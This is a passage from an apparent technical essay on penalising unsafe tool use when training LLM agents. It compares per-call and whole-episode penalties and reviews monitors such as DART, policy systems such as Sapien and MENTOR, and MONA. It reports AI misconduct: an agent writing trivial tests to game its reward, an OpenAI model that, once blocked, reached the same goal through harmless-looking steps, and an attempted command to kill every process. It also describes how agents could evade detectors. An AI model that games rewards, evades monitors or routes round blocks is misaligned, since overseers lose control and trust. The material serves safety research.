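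With this label, the trainer doesn't have to predict the route. The label catches a summary whether the agent publishes, emails or uploads it, regardless of the number of steps in between.

A language model can draw on anything it has read, so any text the agent writes after call 5 could contain information from the customer table. A cautious system therefore labels all of it, including an unrelated report on disk space, and the detector would then flag harmless publishing for the rest of the episode. A less cautious system labels only files that visibly contain customer data. In a sandbox, the trainer invents the customers and can search every published file for their names. That search would miss a summary by region, and whether such a summary counts as customer data is a question of policy.

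Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, note two further limits of existing systems. Someone has to label the data sources by hand. The systems are also designed mainly to stop untrusted input from steering the agent, so they approve any action that such input has not influenced. The backup agent's disclosure can happen without an attacker, so such a system would allow it unless it also tracked confidential data.

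### Rules about sequences

A third option is to write rules about the order of calls. Linear temporal logic is a standard notation for this, in which $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point from here on". For any folder $x$, a rule for the backup agent could be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{wrote customer data to } x \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{publish } x\big)$$

that is, once the agent has written customer data to a folder, it must never publish that folder. The rule tracks each folder separately, so the agent can still publish others. A second rule has to cover the reverse order, in which the agent publishes the folder first and then writes the summary into it.

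Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, used rules like these as a training reward. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO on 300 examples of three to seven calls each. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the correct answer, and a quarter for similarity to a reference sequence. On call patterns left out of training, accuracy rose by 38 points and compliance by 17.5.

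So a small model can learn rules about the order of tool calls from a single score for the whole run. However, the tasks were arithmetic with generically named tools, and breaking a rule caused no harm. Averaging weakens the deterrent, as with Loye and colleagues' graded score. If the rule against publishing customer data carried a twentieth of the total weight, breaking it would lower the reward by only 0.025.

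Writing the rules takes work, and researchers have begun to use language models to do it. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), several models translate a company's written manual into temporal rules and limits on call arguments. One model drafts the rules, another writes test cases, and they revise until the two agree. Software then works out, for each point in a run, which calls break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, and which bring the task closer to completion. While the agent works, the system blocks the calls that lead to violations and suggests one that advances the task. For example, if the manual requires a distance check before any booking and the agent tries to book a train without one, the system returns the rule and suggests the check.

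Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the pass rate rose from 62% to 77% on one set of operations tasks and from 21% to 40% on a set of retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 8 points on the first set and 3 on the second, which is within the margin of error. The translation needed a strong model to work well. Agreement with the test cases doesn't prove that the rules capture the manual, and a trainer who used the rules as a detector would pass any mistakes in them on to the agent.

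*Sapien* instead specifies which sequences the agent may follow. Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and the tool documentation, but no data from the run, and writes a policy in an extended form of regular expressions, a notation for patterns. The policy can refer to earlier results. For "pay my Acme invoice", it would require the agent to read the invoices before allowing one payment, to Acme, for an amount that appears in them. For the backup agent, it might allow the agent to publish only a report that contains job numbers from the failure log.

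Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely, then checked whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal.

| Share of attacks the policy rules out | List of allowed tools | *Sapien* |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, short tasks (949 attacks, four models) | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks (212 attacks, one model) | 32.4% | 64.6% |
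| Toolathlon, 20-task subset (40 attacks, four models) | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The gap is wider on Toolathlon because the attacks there abuse tools that the task needs, much as the backup agent's disclosure does. On each benchmark, more than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as the contents of a report, which fixed code can't judge.

Both systems block calls at run time, and neither paper trains an agent with the verdicts. Anyone who did so would have to look closely at the false alarms. On Toolathlon, *Sapien* blocked about two calls per task in runs with no attacker, and the agent usually got past the block within one retry. Some blocks came from wrong guesses about the data, such as a policy that required a hotel's full name when the database held a shorter one. With a penalty of λ per blocked call, an honest agent would lose about 2λ per task. Generating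 a policy took 148 seconds per task on average, but that matters less in training, where all the episodes in a GRPO group could share one policy.

### Judges that read the run so far

A language model, such as TS-Guard, can also read the history and decide whether the latest call completes a harmful sequence. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) mentions AgentDoG, a guard model trained to assess and diagnose whole trajectories. Loye and colleagues' checklists can catch harm from a combination of calls only if the model that wrote them included a check for it.

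A judge that reads only finished runs can detect a disclosure, but the trainer then has to find the call that caused it. A judge that reads the run so far after each call can identify that call directly, because its verdict first changes there. If call 14 of 20 causes the disclosure, the trainer should penalize only call 14. The disclosure remains in the run after that, so penalizing every flagged step would also penalize calls 15 to 20, which didn't cause it.

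Judging the run so far after every call takes a lot of computation. Over 20 calls of equal length, the judge reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 call-lengths of text, about ten times the length of the run. Over 100 calls it reads about 50 times the length, although saving and reusing its work on earlier text would reduce the computation considerably.

### A running total of internal changes

Wang and colleagues avoid a separate judge by measuring the agent's own model. As a language model processes text, it represents its input as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Their monitor, DART, checks how far the hidden state moves each time new text arrives, along a direction that separates harmful runs from harmless ones. If $h_i$ is the hidden state before piece $i$ and $u$ is the direction, then

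$$r_i = (h_{i+1} - h_i) \cdot u, \qquad S_t = \sum_{i \le t} r_i$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. Several small movements can trigger it even if none of them would do so alone. Because each term cancels part of the next, the sum equals $(h_{t+1} - h_0) \cdot u$, the distance between the first hidden state and the current one. The monitor therefore depends on the model's current state to summarize the run.

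Ordinary work also moves the hidden state, and these movements add up over a long run. Wang and colleagues therefore remove from $u$ the average movement in harmless runs and the main ways it varies. On ASEval, a benchmark where attackers plant one or two harmful instructions in an otherwise harmless run, this raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40% to 60–85%, depending on the model. When the alarm goes off, software identifies the piece with the largest $r_i$ in a reminder to the agent to reconsider. The figures below are for six open models, and all but the detection rates are averages.

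| | MT-AgentRisk (every turn adds to the harm) | ASEval (about a quarter of the pieces are harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs detected | 100% | 60–85% |
| False alarms on harmless runs | 12% | 0% |
| Attack success, without and with the monitor | 84%, 25% | 97%, 52% |
| Harmless runs completed without a refusal, without and with | 93%, 85% | 97%, 97% |

On MT-AgentRisk, the monitor detected every attack, but a quarter still succeeded because some models ignored the reminder. In the paper, an attack counts as successful if the agent's last response isn't a refusal, so these figures measure the agent's final message rather than what happened to the files.

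The monitor may also help identify which step to penalize. On ASEval, the largest movement fell on a planted instruction 78–83% of the time for five of the six models, compared with 22–30% by chance. That result is weak evidence about composed harm, though, because a planted instruction is harmful by itself.

Training an agent on this signal would be risky. Each update changes the model's hidden states, so the direction $u$ could stop representing what it did before. The agent could also lower $S_t$ without changing its behavior. Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by using the monitor only at run time.

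### Training on unfinished runs

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, train on the conversation history, using supervised learning and no penalty. They start with conversations that spread a harmful objective over several turns and cut each one just before the agent responds to the last request. They then give the same model the whole objective in one plain statement, which makes the harm easier to recognize, and the model produces refusals. They keep the refusals that end the task properly and use them as the correct responses to the original conversations.

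Dai and colleagues keep the agent's model fixed and train a small add-on that condenses the conversation so far into eight vectors, which go into the model's input before each action. A second training objective keeps the agent's behavior on harmless tasks close to what it was.

They trained on 55 file-system tasks and tested on MT-AgentRisk, the same benchmark as Wang and colleagues. The cleanest results come from the 295 tasks in eight other tool domains, because the figures for all 365 tasks include the training tasks.

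| Attack success | Without the add-on | With the add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, new tool domains | 59.0% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, new tool domains | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, new tool domains | 63.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AgentDojo | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, AgentDojo | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, AgentDojo | 4.1% | 3.5% |

Here an attack counts as successful if the agent completes the harmful objective, whatever it writes afterwards. This is a better measure than a refusal in the final response because, as Dai and colleagues note, a model can refuse in its text and still issue the forbidden call. The agents refused none of 50 harmless tasks. The gains on AgentDojo are much smaller, which makes sense because its attacks hide instructions in tool results rather than spreading a request over several turns.

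The add-on learns to stop, which is right when the whole task is harmful. But the backup agent's task is legitimate, and it should finish by sending the contractor a list of job numbers, so the correct response in a training example would have to be that list, not a refusal. Restating the run in one place could still help a trainer build a detector, because it is easier to judge the description "publish a summary of customer accounts" than to piece it together from calls 5, 9 and 14.

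### Which call to penalize

Once the detector can recognize the disclosure, the trainer has to choose whether to penalize the last call, every call that contributed, or the whole episode.

The penalty is usually best placed on the call that completes the harmful pattern, for the same reason as with the purge of old copies in the previous section. After calls 5 and 9, the agent could still have finished without harm by publishing a different file. If the agent had instead published the folder at call 3 and written the summary at call 14, the write would be the call to penalize.

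Penalizing every contributing call discourages necessary work. Suppose the agent reads the customer table in 90 of 100 episodes and 10 of those end in a disclosure. If each contributing call loses λ, the agent loses an average of 10/90 λ, or about 0.11λ, each time it reads a table it needs. This penalty disappears once the agent stops publishing customer data, but by then it may have learned to write reports without checking whose records are affected. A trajectory-level penalty has the same average effect on the reading call and also adds noise to the calls that had no part in the harm. If λ is instead split among the three calls, each share may be too small to deter the agent, as the previous section described.

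An earlier call deserves a penalty when it was a mistake in itself. If the contractor needed only job numbers, the agent had no reason to put names and account numbers in the summary. A rule that reports contain only the fields the task needs would make call 9 a violation, so the harm would no longer come only from permitted calls. An earlier call also deserves a penalty if it removes the last chance to avoid the harm. If a scheduled job publishes the reports folder every midnight, the agent's last chance to prevent publication is to not write the summary there. *MENTOR*'s analysis of unavoidable violations would mark that write as unsafe.

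An agent breaks some rules by failing to make a call. For example, it may be allowed to publish a folder for the contractor but required to make it private again before it finishes. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules only after the run ends, because no partial run can show that the agent has broken them. A trajectory-level penalty suits these rules. *MENTOR* instead treats finishing as a call and blocks it while a duty remains unmet, so a trainer could put the penalty on the agent's decision to finish.

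### Removing the reward for preparation

All of these approaches depend on a detector that recognizes the pattern. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), addresses the case where nobody can recognize it. It focuses on multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward from an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps.

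Because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards, a preparatory step earns credit for what it makes possible. In the backup example, the finished task at call 20 reinforces calls 5 and 9. MONA cuts this link and trains each action only on

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a set of rules, but it must not use the observed results of the action. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that the overseer understands each step well enough to approve it.

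Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current state, immediate reward and approval, but not later states and rewards. If the backup agent published an empty folder at call 3 so that a later summary would reach the contractor, the later success would not increase the reward for call 3. That reward would depend only on how an overseer judged publishing an empty folder for no stated reason.

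In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash agent wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code passed, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on separate, better tests. An agent trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, and this pattern held across ten training runs. Another experiment used a small grid world where an agent could block a camera and then collect the same reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction that has not been peer reviewed, found reward hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with ideal approval. How to build the approval is still unresolved, because the more it depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

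MONA would not by itself stop the backup agent's disclosure. An overseer who looks at call 14 alone would approve it, just as the single-call detector did, so the overseer also has to read the history. MONA removes the reward for setting up a later payoff, but a bad step can still earn approval.

It also prevents later penalties from affecting earlier calls. If the agent deletes records at call 3 and a restore test fails at call 18, the failure doesn't lower the score of call 3, so the overseer has to object when the deletion happens. And because the task reward usually arrives at the last call, training on the other 19 calls of a 20-call trajectory would depend entirely on the overseer's approval, and a mediocre overseer would limit the agent to mediocre performance.

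The language-model experiments had only two steps per episode, and the longer experiments used the grid world. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the agent will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They also didn't recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, whose risks they considered limited, but they made that judgment before the incidents of 2026.

### OpenAI's long-running model

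OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes composed harm in practice. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Most of the company's controls judged actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. In one case, after being blocked, the model pursued the same goal through steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. Earlier evaluations had not revealed this kind of behavior, and the company paused access.

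OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company also built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. This fits the earlier point that a penalty can't teach an agent to respect an instruction it can no longer access.

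To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and its own staff appear to have judged the severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out before it ran. Like the backup agent's refused deletion, that attempt should count as a violation, but a detector trained on OpenAI's severity labels would learn not to flag it.

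## Choosing a level and combining the two

The cleanest way to choose between the two kinds of penalty would be to train the same language-model agent twice, with the same tasks, detector and λ, applying each deduction to the offending call in one run and to the whole episode in the other. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment like this. Of the experiments described earlier, Li and Shi's tests of RLVP had no whole-episode penalty, and both versions in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* judged whole trajectories. For now, anyone training an agent has to reason from experiments on related questions.

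### Rewarding useful questions in a simulated clinic

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained agents to gather information before acting. Each simulated patient has a hidden condition. At every turn the agent either asks about one finding, such as kidney function, or commits to a clinical action, which ends the episode. The outcome-only reward is

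$$R = U - 0.03\,n$$

where $U$ is the value of the chosen action for the patient's true condition and $n$ is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. The other version of training adds credit for informative questions:

$$R_{\text{train}} = U - 0.03\,n + k \sum_t \Phi_t$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is the drop in uncertainty about the hidden condition after question $t$, measured as entropy, and $k$ is the weight of the credit.

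In the paper subtitled "When Dense Rewards Beat Outcome Rewards", the trainer adds the step credits into one total per dialogue, and GRPO applies that total to everything the agent wrote. Each $\Phi_t$ is the uncertainty before a question minus the uncertainty after it, so the intermediate terms cancel. The total is the starting uncertainty minus the final one, whatever the order of the questions. The experiment therefore tests whether to reward a good procedure as well as a good outcome. It can't show whether credit works better on single steps, although the subtitle suggests a comparison of step-level and episode-level signals.

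Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical language model, on 300 generated cases per task and tested it on 60 new ones, leaving out the question credit during testing. The table covers their main task, the work-up of chest and abdominal pain, with three training runs for each reward. A dialogue counts as near-optimal if its reward is within 0.03 of the best possible policy's reward, which they could compute exactly because they wrote the simulator.

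| | Untrained | Outcome reward only | With question credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.251 | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.313 ± 0.024 |
| Moderate-risk cases with a near-optimal dialogue in 12 tries | 26% | 38% ± 18 | 67% ± 10 |
| Average reward on high-risk cases | 0.160 | 0.098 ± 0.037 | 0.157 ± 0.057 |
| Questions per case | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Training on the outcome alone raised the average reward, but the agent asked fewer questions and did worse on emergencies. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this, just as one who looked only at the growing output of Shen's agents would have missed their rule-breaking. The question credit helped, most clearly on the 35 moderate-risk cases. The test set had only two emergencies, so the evidence on them is very thin. Even with the credit, the agent asked about half as many questions as the best policy, which averages 3.9.

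The weight of the credit didn't transfer between tasks. In a dosing task, where the best policy asks 2.8 questions, the agent asked 1.4 with no credit, 1.2 with $k$ = 0.03, 2.7 with $k$ = 0.1 and 4.1 with $k$ = 0.2. The pain agent had asked too few questions at $k$ = 0.2, but the dosing agent asked too many. Murphy and Saenz warn that trainers have to fit process credit to the task. Their rule of thumb is that the credit for a typical useful question should at least equal the penalty for asking it. In the dosing task, such a question removed about 0.33 units of uncertainty and carried a penalty of 0.03, so $k$ should be about 0.03/0.33, or 0.09.

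Even a well-fitted credit may not raise the reward. At $k$ = 0.1 the dosing agent scored −0.036 on average, against −0.012 with no credit, because asking questions helps little in that task. In a third task, on medication refills, training started from a model that had already learned careful questioning from examples. Training with either reward made it ask fewer questions, and its average reward on high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032 without the credit and to 0.043 with it. The dosing and refill results come from single training runs.

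One more variant did separate the signals, training asking and deciding in separate updates, each with its own reward. At its best point in training, the agent could handle both emergencies. By the end, it could handle only one, was asking 5.0 questions per case, and had become bad at stopping early with low-risk patients.

The backup agent's trainer faces the same problem in setting a bonus for checking archived copies. If the bonus is too small, the agent skips checks, and if it is too large, the agent checks things nobody doubts. Rewarding only the first check of each folder removes part of the problem, much as giving no reward for repeated questions did in the clinic.

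### One warning per step or one per episode

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) directly compares step-level and trajectory-level safety feedback, but trains no model weights. A language model plans its moves through a small grid puzzle with a hidden hazard. In one puzzle, pushing a box into a corner is irreversible. After each episode, the model learns either which steps were dangerous or only that the episode contained danger. After three episodes, it uses its plans and the warnings to rewrite its own instructions. The experiment runs for three such rounds.

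Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with no dangerous steps under both step-level and episode-level feedback, though it sometimes took a round longer with episode-level feedback. In a boat-race puzzle, the model with episode-level feedback started safely, switched to a strategy that set off 45 warnings, and recovered in the next round. Gallego writes that the two levels matched in all environments, but the results table covers only three of the five puzzles. The sample prompt for episode-level feedback also gives the number of warnings, which is more information than a single bit.

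Gallego's result shows that a coarse warning can be enough when a model can reason about it. The model compared a few short plans, identified the move that the dangerous ones shared, and wrote a rule against it. GRPO does no such reasoning, and by the earlier estimate it needs 26 to several thousand episodes to distinguish a bad call from the harmless ones around it. The result therefore better supports having a model read harmful episodes and identify the call that probably caused the harm, as SafeBranch does, than training on one penalty per episode.

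Gallego also added false warnings to between 5% and 50% of harmless steps. At 50%, the average score across the five puzzles fell by only 15%, partly because the model adopted rules such as counting a warning only if it appeared for the same move in two episodes. But in a puzzle where the agent should behave the same whether or not a supervisor is watching, the score fell by 59% when a fifth of the harmless steps carried false warnings. A reinforcement learning update has no comparable way to discount false warnings, because it applies every deduction the detector produces.

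### What false flags cost

A penalty for ordinary mistakes has much the same effect as a false flag. A failed command usually gives the agent useful information, but an agent that loses reward for it has a reason to try less. The ToRL paper, on training models to use code tools, reports that penalizing failed code execution did not improve performance, and Kumar and colleagues leave such a penalty out of their reward. ToRL's result is little evidence about penalties for harm, because an action like deleting unarchived records teaches the agent nothing it needs.

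The expected penalty from false flags grows with the length of the episode. Suppose the backup agent makes 20 harmless calls, λ is 0.5, and the detector wrongly flags 6% of harmless calls. The agent averages 1.2 false flags per episode and loses 0.6 in reward. Its expected task reward for archiving properly is 0.60, so its expected return is zero, the same as if it had never started.

| What the detector judges | Rate of false flags | Expected loss |
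|---|---|---|
| Each of 20 calls | 6% | 0.60 |
| Each of 200 calls | 6% | 6.00 |
| Each of 200 calls | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Each of 20 calls, with at most one deduction per episode | 6% | 0.35 |
| The whole episode, once | 6% | 0.03 |

An agent that makes 200 calls needs a detector with a tenth of the false-positive rate to lose the same amount of reward to false penalties as an agent that makes 20. With a single judgment per episode, length doesn't matter if the judge is equally accurate on long runs. The 6% false-positive rate is realistic, since TS-Guard, the call-level detector described earlier, wrongly flagged about 7% of safe calls on AgentDojo.

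False flags can also make the shortcut more attractive than compliance, because each harmless call risks a penalty and the compliant route has more calls. Suppose deleting the folder takes 8 calls and the detector always catches the deletion. The agent's expected reward is 0.95 for finishing, minus 0.5 for the deletion and 0.21 for false flags on the other seven calls, which comes to 0.24. Archiving earns 0. Without false flags, deleting would earn 0.45 and archiving 0.60, so the penalty would have made archiving the better choice.

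The losses add up this way only if the trainer sums the deductions into one total or counts a penalty against earlier calls. If each deduction affects only the flagged call, the agent weighs an average loss of 0.03 against the value of making that call, and random false flags mostly add noise. In practice, false flags are rarely random. For example, a detector that mistakes copying to the archive for an upload will flag the same useful command nearly every time, and the agent will learn to avoid that command.

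A slower, more careful judge can review the flags before the trainer deducts anything. If it clears 19 out of 20 false flags, the 6% false-flag rate drops to 0.3% and the loss in the 20-call example drops from 0.60 to 0.03. The careful judge runs only on flagged calls.

### Weighing step credit against episode credit

Sometimes the detector can identify that an episode caused harm but not which call caused it. GiGPO, described earlier, handles this by comparing calls made from the same state and adding the result to the episode-level advantage in a fixed proportion. Two newer methods vary that proportion from step to step.

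*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method named GACA, which combines the two advantages as

$$A_t = (1 - w_t)\,A^{\text{episode}}_t + w_t\,A^{\text{step}}_t, \qquad w_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

where $c_t$ measures how surprising the agent's text at step $t$ was. It is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in that turn, divided by the average over all the turns in the episode. A turn of average surprise has $c_t$ = 1, so step credit gets a weight of 0.75. A turn twice as surprising as average relies on step credit alone. Step credit always keeps at least half the weight. Episode credit gets a larger share on routine turns than on surprising ones, but never more than half.

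Comparing alternatives at a surprising step should be informative because the agent could easily have done something else there. Some evidence supports this. At the more surprising of two steps in the same episode, two fresh responses from the model led to different actions 18% of the time, compared with 10% at the less surprising step. The experiment below used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the ALFWorld household tasks described earlier.

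| Credit used in training | Task success |
|---|---|
| Episode credit only | 85.9% |
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture (half and half) | 93.1% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA with its weights shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

Most of the gain comes from simply combining step-level and trajectory-level penalties. Varying the mixture across steps adds almost 4 points more, and the shuffled version suggests that the weights have to go to the right steps. Each row averages three evaluations of a single trained model at the checkpoint with the highest validation score, so results could vary more between training runs than the table suggests.

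Surprise is a questionable basis for weighting step credit when the goal is safety. If an agent has learned to delete unarchived records in nearly every episode, the delete command carries little surprise, so GACA would give step credit less weight at the deletion than at an unusual but harmless call.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, keep the episode-level advantage at full strength and vary how much of the step-level one to add:

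$$A = A^{\text{episode}} + w(s)\,A^{\text{step}}, \qquad w(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance of the return for a fixed action}}{\text{total variance of the return}}$$

The return is the reward that follows from state $s$. If the return depends mostly on the action the agent chose in $s$, $w(s)$ is close to 1. If the return varies just as much among agents that chose the same action as it does overall, the variation comes from luck or later behavior, and $w(s)$ is close to 0.

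Their example from the shopping benchmark WebShop shows what this corrects. Two agents asked to buy a snack both select the right flavor, but one completes the purchase in 8 steps, while the other visits more pages and takes 23. Discounting makes the slower success worth less, so GiGPO gives the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run. AdaStep gives it 1.07 and 0.35.

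In the earlier backup agent example, four episodes reach the same state. With λ = 1, the two that archive earn 1 and 0, and the two that delete earn 0 and −1. The total variance is 0.5 and the variance within each choice is 0.25, so $w(s)$ = 0.5 (ignoring discounting). Under task reward alone, both choices would earn 1 and 0, and $w(s)$ would be 0. With λ = 3, $w(s)$ would be 0.9. The penalty therefore makes the method rely more on step credit when the agent decides whether to delete.

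Wang and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. With the largest model, the success rate rose from 92.7% under GiGPO to 97.7% on ALFWorld and from 77.6% to 82.4% on WebShop. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of science tasks, it rose by only 0.5 points. Gains of 0.5 to 1 point, which also appeared with other models, are within the variation between training runs.

AdaStep can compute its weight only when agents tried at least two different actions from the same state, with at least two results for each. Otherwise it usually adds the step credit at full strength. Backup agents that write their own shell commands would rarely produce such repeats, so for them AdaStep would behave much like GiGPO.

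The experiments on both methods measured task success but not violations. The methods also help the trainer decide which calls to blame, which is unnecessary if a good rule on calls has already identified the deletion at call 7.

### A combined reward for the backup agent

The backup agent's trainer can use rules on calls for the harms that software recognizes immediately and a final-state check for the harms those rules miss. Both may detect the same deletion, so the formula needs to prevent a double charge. Let $h$ run over the separate harms in an episode, such as each lost folder, each widened permission and each outside transfer. Then

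$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda \sum_h \max(c_h, s_h)$$

where $c_h$ is 1 if a rule on calls detected harm $h$ and $s_h$ is 1 if the final-state check did. If both are 1, the maximum is still 1. A cap on the total, say 3λ, keeps one disastrous episode from distorting the rest of its group.

In practice the trainer keeps a list of harms for each episode:

1. Before each call, a rule compares the proposed call with the state of the disk and the archive. If the call would destroy unarchived records, the rule adds those records and the call's number to the list.
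2. After the episode, the final-state check looks for records missing from both places and adds only those not already on the list.
3. For each new entry, the trainer searches the sandbox's log for the call that removed the records, such as a script with an innocent name.
4. The trainer places each deduction on the call in the list. If no call can be found, the deduction falls on the whole episode.

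The table gives the agent's expected reward for each route. It assumes, for illustration, that λ is 1 and that the rules catch 80% of deletions and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless calls. It also assumes that the final-state check catches 90% of deletions, including 90% of those the rules miss, and wrongly reports a loss in 1% of clean episodes. The "slow archive" column is for the machine from the earlier example where archiving finishes the backup only 10% of the time. The table omits the effects of false flags on the other two routes, which are about 0.01 at most.

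| Reward | Archiving | Archiving, slow archive | Deleting | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0 |
| With rules on calls | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |
| With the final-state check | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 |
| With both, one charge per harm | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0 |

On the ordinary machine, either detector alone is enough to make archiving the best choice. On the machine with the slow archive, deleting still earns more reward than archiving when only the rules are used. Adding the final-state check raises the share of deletions caught to 98%, which makes archiving the best choice there too.

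The margin over doing nothing is only 0.07 on the slow machine, and a larger λ would shrink it. Giving the agent more turns, so that archiving finishes more often, would widen it far more than adjusting λ. To keep task reward as the main incentive, the trainer should deduct reward only for harm, not for failed commands or long episodes, and check that the agent earns clearly more than zero for complying on every kind of training task.

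Penalizing the same loss at both the step and trajectory levels can discourage an agent from attempting hard tasks. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 1 and each penalty is 1. A careful agent finishes 15% of the time and accidentally loses a record in 10% of its episodes, and both detectors catch every loss. With one penalty per loss, its expected reward is 0.05, so the task is still worth attempting. With two, its expected reward is −0.05, so it does better by doing nothing.

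The single total is useful for checking incentives. During training, the trainer can apply the deductions separately to the offending calls, as RLVP does with its two channels, and rescale λ to match the task advantages.

### Matching the harm to the level

Whether to penalize one call depends mainly on whether the detector can reliably identify that call. The final answer is a poor place to look because a harmless-looking response can hide risks in intermediate steps. *TRACE* (2026), which classifies whole agent trajectories as safe or unsafe, gives permission escalation and hidden data theft as examples. The table applies this criterion to the backup agent.

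| Kind of harm | Example | How to detect it | Where the penalty falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call breaks a stated rule | The agent grants itself administrator rights | A rule on the call | That call |
| The system refuses a forbidden call | A blocked deletion of unarchived records | The log of attempted calls | The refused call |
| Damage appears only later | Records are missing at the end | The final-state check, then the log | The call that removed them, or the whole episode if no call can be found |
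| Permitted calls combine into harm | The agent publishes a folder that holds customer data | Labels that follow the data | The call that completes the harm |
| A total exceeds its limit | The agent copies 600 customer rows when the limit is 500 | A running total | The call that passes the limit |
| The agent omits a required step | A folder stays public after the job | A check when the agent finishes | The decision to finish, or the whole episode |
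| Harm would follow after the episode | The agent shortens the retention period on unarchived records | A rule on the setting, or a run with the clock moved forward | The call that changed the setting |
| The conduct of the whole run is at fault | The final report hides a mistake | A judge that reads the full trajectory | The whole episode |

Judges are mostly suited to the harms in the last row, where no fixed rule can express the standard. A graded score for the whole run, like the one from Loye and colleagues, suits this kind of harm better than a deduction on any single call. Its weight should be small enough that a mistaken verdict can't cancel the reward for finished, compliant work.

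### What OpenAI changed in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes changes to training after the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. For reinforcement learning on its most capable models, the company says it is improving its reward models to better detect and discourage unsafe behavior across tasks and environments. It says it is also training models to be more honest about their actions and working to reduce behavior that exploits weak rewards, graders or tools.

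The same statement describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that use more compute and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

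This arrangement resembles the two-stage detector in the false-flag example, with frequent checks that take little compute followed by a careful review of the few cases those checks flag. But the monitor's stated purpose is to alert staff and stop runs, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor's findings also affect the reward, or whether its reward models penalize single calls or whole episodes. If a trainer did feed such a monitor's verdicts into the reward, the reviewed verdicts would be safer to train on than the raw alarms, which would carry the same risk as training on DART, the monitor of internal changes described earlier.

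## Checking whether the penalty worked

The expected rewards in the previous section show what training favors, not what a particular agent has learned. A fall in violations during training doesn't settle the question either, since the agent may have learned to evade the detector. A reasonable test of the backup agent has six parts:

1. Set aside tasks that the agent never saw in training, and choose the number of runs in advance.
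2. Run the untrained model, a copy trained on task reward alone and the penalized copy on the same tasks.
3. Include pairs of tasks that differ only in what the agent may do, tasks with late or composed harms, and episodes longer than those in training.
4. Run the tasks with the blocker on and again with it off.
5. Score the runs with a detector that played no part in training, and have people review a sample.
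6. Repeat the training several times before drawing conclusions about the method.

### Five measures

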